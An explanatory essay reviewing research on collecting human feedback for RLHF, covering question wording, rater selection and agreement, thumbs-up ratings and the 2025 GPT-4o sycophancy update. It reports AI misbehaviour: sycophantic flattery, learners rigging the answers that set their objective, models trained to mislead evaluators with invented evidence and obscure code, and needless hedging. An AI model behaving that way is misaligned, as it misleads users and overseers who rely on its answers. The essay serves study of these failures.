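Using the real task's points to teach people a rule is unrealistic, since a developer who had those points wouldn't need labels. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the driving game and then applied it in a new game, where a spaceship had to reach Earth. The ship lost at least 5 points on every move unless it picked up gold, and it lost 100 for hitting a sheep.

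Training in partial return carried over well, but training in regret did not, with 72.6% of the trained group's answers matching the rule, compared with 72.9% in the control group. The researchers attribute this to fatigue. To find a clip's regret, people have to work out the best route from wherever it ends, and they had just learned two games and a method of calculation. The regret group found it harder to stay focused, averaging 2.4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They also gave lower ratings to their own ability to judge the measure they had been taught, at 4.6 compared with 6.0.

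These differences are significant, but a score of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale, so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. The control group also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room to improve. People seem to judge regret well enough by intuition, and making them calculate it may interfere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to estimate it quickly instead.

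The learned reward still improved with regret training in the new game, even though the answers matched the rule no better than before. The researchers don't explain why. The improvement could be due to chance, since each group had only ten people and there was no statistical test of the difference.

### Changing only the question

The easiest change was to replace one sentence on the screen. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted on them, rejecting alternatives such as "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" and "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

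Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about 10 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. The researchers report a slight trend toward regret, but only one of their two measures shows it. On the other, the share of matching answers fell by about one percentage point. Both wordings led to learned rewards that were better than those from the neutral question.

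A second wording experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A van that is already close to its destination shouldn't enter a tunnel, but if it does, it might come out even closer. Regret penalizes the decision to enter, while a third rule, the change in expected return, gives credit for where the van ended up. To encourage people to use this third rule, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

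The wording barely changed how many answers matched the intended rule (69.4%, against 67.8% in the control group). On the other measure, it unintentionally produced a significant increase in the fit with regret. The decision-making question, which was supposed to encourage regret, lowered the share of answers matching it from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this wasn't significant. Good intuitions about how people will read a sentence are evidently not enough, so a developer would have to test a new wording on people before relying on it.

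There are two other reasons to be cautious about the wording results. In the first wording experiment, each group's 450 or so answers came from nine people, but the statistical tests treated every answer as independent, so one person's unusual habits could look like an effect of the question. The comprehension and attention checks removed 33 of the 60 people who took part, so the results describe people who understood the game well.

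### Do these answers still measure anything?

Pollsters would probably be uneasy that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose questions for their influence on the answers, since pollsters try to avoid such influence. An interface that can push people toward whichever rule the algorithm assumes might be producing the evidence it is supposed to collect.

The researchers reply that their interventions change only how people use their values to choose, not the values themselves. The point values stayed the same in every group, and a person who thinks a coin is worth 1 point can report which van has the higher score or which made the better decision without changing their mind about coins. The researchers also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the points better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best, but with on-screen figures and with training in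 the same game, each group's answers fitted its own rule best.

This is a good defence of the experiments, but they gave everyone the values in advance. People who judge a chatbot's advice on a divorce don't get a table of points first. The defence works only if people have values before they are asked, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that they always do. They cite a classic 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many had no opinion and answered anyway. In other cases, people work out a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They may choose differently depending on whether a doctor talks of 90% survival or 10% mortality.

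Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two sets of RLHF data. Removing the raters who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping raters will always change some close votes, but a shift this large is harder to dismiss, because purely random answers would add scatter without necessarily pushing the average one way. The researchers accept that people usually have real preferences when one reply is clearly better. They are concerned about questions of values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

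They recommend repeating a question later, rewording it or changing the order of the options. A preference that stays the same in all three cases is probably real. The different wordings in the driving game don't test this, because they weren't meant to be equivalent. A person can think, without contradiction, that one van had better immediate results and the other made better decisions. Similarly, winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying a ticket is still a bad bet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the lottery example to argue for collecting both kinds of answer, since each gives the algorithm information that the other doesn't.

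Consistency is also a limited test, because people can each answer consistently but interpret the question differently. When a developer asks which reply is more "helpful", one person may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. The developer would then mistake their different readings for different values. A narrower question would get them all to judge the same thing. This is the best argument for deliberate wording, and it holds even if values change. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to choose a rule, though it seems neutral, and the algorithm then interprets all the answers by a single rule.

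A narrower question gives the developer more control over what counts as good. Developers already have a lot of that control, according to *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026). They tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into a single answer. The paper treats RLHF as partly survey research and partly content moderation. It finds that RLHF falls short of established survey standards, including those for whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and which population the raters represent. It also finds that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess the results. Publishing the exact question and the raters' training would at least show outsiders how a developer had influenced the answers.

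### Answering as a teacher

People also adjust their answers without any help from the interface. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who only wanted money would accept any offer, but people often turn down unfair ones.

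Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half of them supposedly from a person and half from an AI. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Beforehand, 110 of them learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and they saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. This group rejected significantly more offers of $3 or less than the 103 people in the control group (p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ on higher offers.

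People who expected to face the AI they trained could have been protecting their own future earnings, so Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with a third group. These 107 people knew that only others would face the AI they trained. They also rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and about as many as the people who expected to face the AI themselves.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, the change persisted after the training ended, which suggests it had become a habit.

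It's less clear what participants were trying to do. According to the university's release, the researchers didn't ask them for their reasons. Kool, one of the researchers, suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Rejecting one cost a participant at most 15 cents, and nobody explained how the AI would learn from the choices.

Whether the extra rejections count as error depends on what the system is for. An AI that uses them to predict how people bargain will expect too many refusals, but one that uses them to decide what to offer will make fairer proposals, which may be what the people training it wanted. Problems arise when people answer in order to teach the system but the algorithm treats their answers as reports, as may have happened with the Atari contractors.

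### Learners that gain by steering the answers

In the cases so far, researchers or respondents influenced the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how the learner can influence them. The problem arises when a system learns its objective while pursuing it. Some objectives are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that can affect people's answers does better by its own measure if those answers give it an easy objective.

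Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and becomes whatever that parent recommends. Being a banker is an easy way to earn reward and yields 10, while being a doctor yields 1. How much the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child expects | What choosing a parent can do | Type of learning process |
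|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Nothing, because the answer is the same either way | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It can change the answer, but not the odds of hearing "banker" | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the answer | Riggable |

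A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the objective it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, and riggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the objective so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that its objective will be "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will reverse the objective.

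Riggable processes are worse because they can lead to a loss whichever objective is right. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If the child now loses 1 point by asking the mother, then asking her leaves the child a point worse off than asking the father, whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, because a banker would get 10 − 1 = 9 points and a doctor only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of certain loss if the designer relabels the objectives suitably.

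They also trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. One agent could predict that its mother would say "banker", but its learning process counted the answer only after it had asked. So it walked to her and back before collecting the money, and received a reward of 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have received by going straight to the money.

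Another agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but its objective remained an even mixture of the two careers until it asked. Under that mixture, the money was worth 5, half of 10, so the agent avoided both parents and took the money, scoring 4.9. It scored −0.1 under the objective it would have learned from either parent, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

These toy agents show what the mathematics allows, but they are not evidence that current systems manipulate people. A robot that picks questions by information gain has no incentive to favor one answer over another. The risk arises when the same reward covers both asking and acting. Such a system could influence answers without lying, by choosing whom to ask, when to ask or how to word the question. The driving-game experiments suggest that wording alone can move answers by 10 percentage points without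 anyone noticing a trick.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the objective on what people would have said if the learner had not interfered. They compare three instructions about a message in an envelope. An agent told to follow the message that someone wrote an hour ago can't change it. An agent told to follow the message that will be there in an hour can write its own. An agent told to follow the message that would have been there if nobody had turned the agent on can't change that message by writing its own. In the grid, they defined the right objective as whatever the mother would say if asked. The agent that could predict her answer then went straight to the money, and the agent that had previously avoided its parents fetched the stethoscope.

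The proposal requires someone to decide in advance whose answer counts and what question they would answer. It also conflicts with collecting fresh labels during training, which can close loopholes in the reward model, as it did in the Atari games. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable.

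## Paid comparisons and thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to answer in a particular way for one experiment. OpenAI has done this on a larger scale, hiring contractors to compare texts, teaching them how and monitoring their work. It has also trained ChatGPT on clicks from ordinary users, who are not taught how to answer.

### Choosing labellers who agree with the researchers

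In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An earlier project of the same kind had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought fairly poor. The labellers had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original text.

To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers. They then wrote instructions for a larger group, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they were told straight away which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

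The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and is similar in style. Labellers had no formula for weighing these qualities against each other, so they had to learn how through practice and feedback.

Before comparing two summaries, labellers read them without the original post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. People who have already read the post fill in gaps without noticing, so this step revealed ambiguities that would confuse someone who had only the summary. Labellers then rated the pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that A was better to confident that B was better. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they did not earn more by rushing.

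Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers' answers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers also answered some of the queries, held office hours and dismissed the labellers who did worst. Most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and summaries written by Reddit users, so that the researchers could detect any gradual change in standards. The early model's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

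Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this approach to almost anything a customer might type. They turned GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Because some prompts were on sensitive topics, candidates for the labelling work took a screening test. The test measured how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank replies, and how well they wrote replies to delicate requests. Candidates also said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a writing score of 6 out of 7, and selected around 40 people.

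### Turning rankings into pairs

InstructGPT's labellers first rated each reply separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the four to nine replies to each prompt, and could record ties.

The reward model learns from pairs, so the researchers split each ranking into all the pairs it contained. A ranking of K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Many of those 36 results follow from the others, so a ranking of nine without ties carries at most about 18.5 bits of information.

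When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. This happened because the pairs overlapped. In a ranking of nine, every reply appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their penalties. Each ranking then counts once, regardless of its length, and the model only has to score each reply once.

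### What agreement can show

Both teams measured how often two people preferred the same text.

| People | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | Summaries from an early model | 77% |
| Two researchers | Summaries from an early model | 73% |
| Two researchers who had discussed the pair | Summaries | About 95% |
| Two labellers | Summaries used for training | 72% |
| The majority of three labellers, and a researcher | Summaries used for training | 77% |
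| Two labellers who had passed the screening test | InstructGPT replies | 73% |
| Two labellers who had not taken it | InstructGPT replies | 77% |

We can roughly estimate the error behind these figures by assuming that every pair has a right answer and that each person finds it with probability q, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 72% of the time, q is about 0.83. A majority of three such people is right about 92% of the time and should agree with an equally skilled researcher on about 78% of pairs, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

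The labellers' disagreements therefore look much like independent errors, which extra labels can average out. OpenAI still collected only one label for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible. Removing low-confidence answers made the reward model less accurate, and removing the labellers with the poorest agreement did not improve it.

But the calculation works just as well if the "right" answer is only what the researchers taught the labellers to prefer. OpenAI selected labellers for agreeing with its researchers and showed them where they disagreed with the researchers. High agreement after that is good evidence that the labellers learned the researchers' standard. It can't show that the standard is good or reveal an error that everybody makes, such as missing a false claim in a long answer.

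A shared taste for longer summaries, for example, would raise agreement. The trained models wrote longer summaries than people did, and adjusting for length cut their advantage over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

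Ouyang and colleagues screened InstructGPT's labellers with a test designed largely to find people who notice harmful or sensitive content. The test didn't make the labellers more consistent with one another, since people who hadn't taken it agreed more. But agreement on ordinary replies is a poor measure of how well people notice such content.

### What the labels taught

The labels were very effective. A summarizing model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat the Reddit users' own summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate those summaries won 43%. Labellers also preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to replies from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where a reply should use only the text provided,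 21% of replies from InstructGPT models contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training labels liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model hadn't simply learned the particular preferences of the 40 contractors who labelled its training data.

A system could gain only so much from the labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizing models, each optimized harder than the last for an early reward model's scores. People liked the summaries better at first, then less. Under the heaviest training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

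InstructGPT also learned unwanted habits, such as hedging when a question had a clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from their instructions to labellers, which said to reward replies that admit uncertainty. If so, the labellers followed the instructions correctly, and the reward model learned from their choices to score vague replies highly.

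The instructions to labellers also changed between training and testing. When labelling the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. Most of the labellers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and decided difficult cases. The prompts came mainly from customers, many of whom had joined through a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees. The labellers had not written these prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

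### One signal among several

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Developers first trained the model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. They then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which favored replies that were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written guidelines and popular with users. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, and OpenAI called choosing the right set of signals a difficult question.

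In late April 2025, the company got this balance wrong and released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses this term for AI systems that single-mindedly pursue human approval, often by flattering people or agreeing with them when a better answer would do neither. The updated model also reinforced users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

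Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, on 2 May, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

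The account gives no weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal gives the frank reply 0 and the flattering one 3. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 1.8 to 1.2. If it has 40%, the flattering reply wins by the same score, even though the primary signal hasn't changed. The two replies tie at 25%, so near that weight even a small adjustment can reverse which reply the model learns to give.

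The evidence that the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery is circumstantial. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The accounts also differ slightly, since in the first OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while in the second the reward signal based on them is new. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

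### Why the tests passed

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, noticed a change. Some worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem.

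OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and how people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so this trial was poor evidence that the new training signal was safe. Bansal and colleagues had the same problem when reward models trained on comparisons looked better in tests that also used comparisons.

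OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experts. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user metrics look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

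### What a thumb records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating from a user has some advantages over a contractor's label. The user wrote the request, so they don't have to guess what it meant. Ratings also come from ordinary use, with no need to screen or train raters. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

But a click records only how someone felt about one reply when they read it. They may not have seen an alternative, so they can't say whether a franker reply would have been better. They also don't know how the advice will turn out. If ChatGPT encourages someone to quit their job on impulse, they would click thumbs-up long before running out of money. The click doesn't record why they liked or disliked the reply, or what other people affected by it think.

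Ratings also come only from readers who choose to click, which can make one reply look better than another that satisfies just as many people. Suppose 1,000 people read a frank reply, another 1,000 read a flattering one, and 700 in each group are satisfied. If 5% of the dissatisfied readers click thumbs-down, each reply gets 15 of those. If 1% of the satisfied readers click thumbs-up for the frank reply and 4% do for the flattering one, the replies get 7 and 28 of those. Thumbs-up then make up 32% of the clicks on the frank reply and 65% of the clicks on the flattering one. A system trained on these clicks would learn to flatter, even though flattery would satisfy no more people.

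Longer-term measures would capture some of what thumbs-up ratings miss, but they would take longer to collect and be harder to trace to a particular reply. Someone who is still satisfied with ChatGPT after three months may have had hundreds of conversations with it.

### When every option is alike

Contractors and users can both judge only the replies a developer shows them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the options are secular, a religious respondent can still pick the best of them, and the label will look normal. But religious and secular respondents may well make the same choice, and then the system learns nothing about how their preferences differ.

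The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, each with one balanced reply and two that leaned toward opposite values. Most of the contrasts were between traditional and religious values and secular ones, or between economic and physical security and self-expression, two dimensions that social scientists use to compare cultures. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among the three prepared replies and an ordinary one from a language model.

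In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced replies but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and an AI judge placed the answers on the same two scales. In English, the models' averages fell almost entirely on the side of secular values and self-expression, a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time.

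Developers usually get variety by raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. This didn't reliably help, since a model can express the same values in different words. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by asking a model to write all four replies at once and make them "represent diverse values". Writing the replies together makes each one less likely to resemble the others. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. The researchers then tried four ways of adapting a model to people with particular values, and all four worked substantially better with these sets. One model prompted this way was also a better source of options than ordinary replies from 21 models.

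The 41% figure is less precise than it looks. Each person answered only about seven prompts on each dimension, so some of the spread between people is probably chance. The AI judge was also only 80–91% accurate on the prepared replies. The finding that traditional replies were scarce is better supported, because the same kind of judging detected them in four times as many sets once the researchers changed the instruction.

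Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so developers can see where people disagree. Developers could rarely see this in InstructGPT's data, because most comparisons had only one labeller.

### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI also deliberately varied the options when it compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the public guidelines for its models' behavior that it introduced in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that put more emphasis on customization and intellectual freedom.

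For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. The company chose prompts where the best reply might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four replies and explained their choices without reading the Model Spec. Three of the replies represented different realistic views of how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, so OpenAI could compare the document with what people wanted.

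People agreed with the AI ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the AI rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher recognised from one conversation that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

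The 80% agreement between the AI model and participants may partly reflect the model's earlier training, not just support for the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

People's preferences about individual replies also don't establish what general rule they would support. Someone may reasonably prefer the more permissive of two replies to a request for erotica without considering children's safety, or prefer a persuasive political message without considering the effects of a chatbot sending such messages to millions of people. OpenAI raised both problems itself. It didn't later ask the participants whether they supported the changes it drew from their answers.

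### Guidance that labels used to carry

In 2022, OpenAI's guidance reached InstructGPT mainly through the people who wrote example replies and ranked the model's own. For example, OpenAI instructed labellers in the final evaluation to favour clear language, mark down rambling, and reward a reply that asked for clarification when a request was too confusing. A reward model has to infer such guidance from the rankings alone. The pumpkin reply suggests how a sensible instruction can become a bad habit in the process.

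The Model Spec puts this kind of guidance into text that anyone can read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the guidance into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. The model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever else the user says, but it should normally agree to insult a user who asks for it for fun, because the rule against abuse is only a default. Labels convey this distinction poorly, because a label that marks a polite reply as better than a rude one doesn't record whether politeness is compulsory or just a sensible guess about what the user would like.

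People can also argue about a written rule. OpenAI points out that if the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the model would decide what that means, and the public would have nothing specific to dispute. The company doesn't think greater intelligence removes the problem, because a smarter model still has to make trade-offs that people disagree about.

Developers still have to train a model to follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says that no single method teaches everything in it and that training can accidentally teach the opposite, so it has published a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the document. The April 2025 update shows why such tests are needed, because its combined rewards favoured sycophancy even though the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged it.

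OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. The company wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the style rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new section explains how models should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants. OpenAI had said in March that some detailed rules existed only because earlier models needed them. One required models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation,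 which newer models learn to do through reinforcement learning.

The new text also addresses the weakness of thumbs-up ratings. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs.

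Mowshowitz finds the new version broadly similar to the old one and likes much of it, but he objects that the retired "style" guidance included a section on loving humanity, which he doesn't see as a matter of style. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. If he is right, the written values don't settle how strongly a model should warn the person with the angry email, and OpenAI will probably still need people to compare actual replies to find out.

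## Helping people judge long or difficult answers

Most people can compare two replies about an angry email by reading them. Judging a long program, or an answer about a long document, is harder because finding an error can take more time than the respondent has. A system trained on hurried judgements of such work may learn to produce answers that only look right, much as the simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object.

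Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a set of about 34. People judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

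The 35 people who judged the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests.

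| | Reading, judgements of similar arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong human judgements, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models gave correct answers hardly more often than before. In the first column, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They were no less careful than before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

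The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. The original model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and in some arguments the model switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people relied on tests they wrote themselves. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find because the code was clearly organised.

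### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for these experiments. The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, and in a check using GPT-4o, more than 85% of these shortened passages were judged to lack the information needed to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model could still learn to be persuasive but couldn't learn to be right.

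Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, but in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. The model or the instructions must therefore have mattered too. They had the computing budget to test only one of the three versions, and they did not repeat the human part of the study.

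Wen and colleagues replied that they had used flawed reward models deliberately, to represent people who don't have time to check a long document, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. This is a reasonable way to study the effects of bad supervision, but the paper had described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few developers would knowingly hide the document from both the model and its judge. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The flattering GPT-4o update is better evidence that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, though the approval in that case came from users' clicks.

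The human results are harder to dismiss, regardless of how the models became persuasive. People judging the reading task had three minutes with the source passage, and they still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

### How far experts agree

Many questions have no answer key, so developers have to rely on expert judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how consistent such judgements are by asking ten AI safety researchers to assess research proposals. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

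Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
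| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't change this overall, but it made confidence more informative. Researchers who felt sure after talking to a colleague agreed 68% of the time with people who hadn't been part of the conversation. Only 65 of the 353 judgements were confident, so this figure could easily be off by ten points.

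Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the 92 labels. Filtering labels this way gives a cleaner set but leaves out the close cases where a system may most need guidance.

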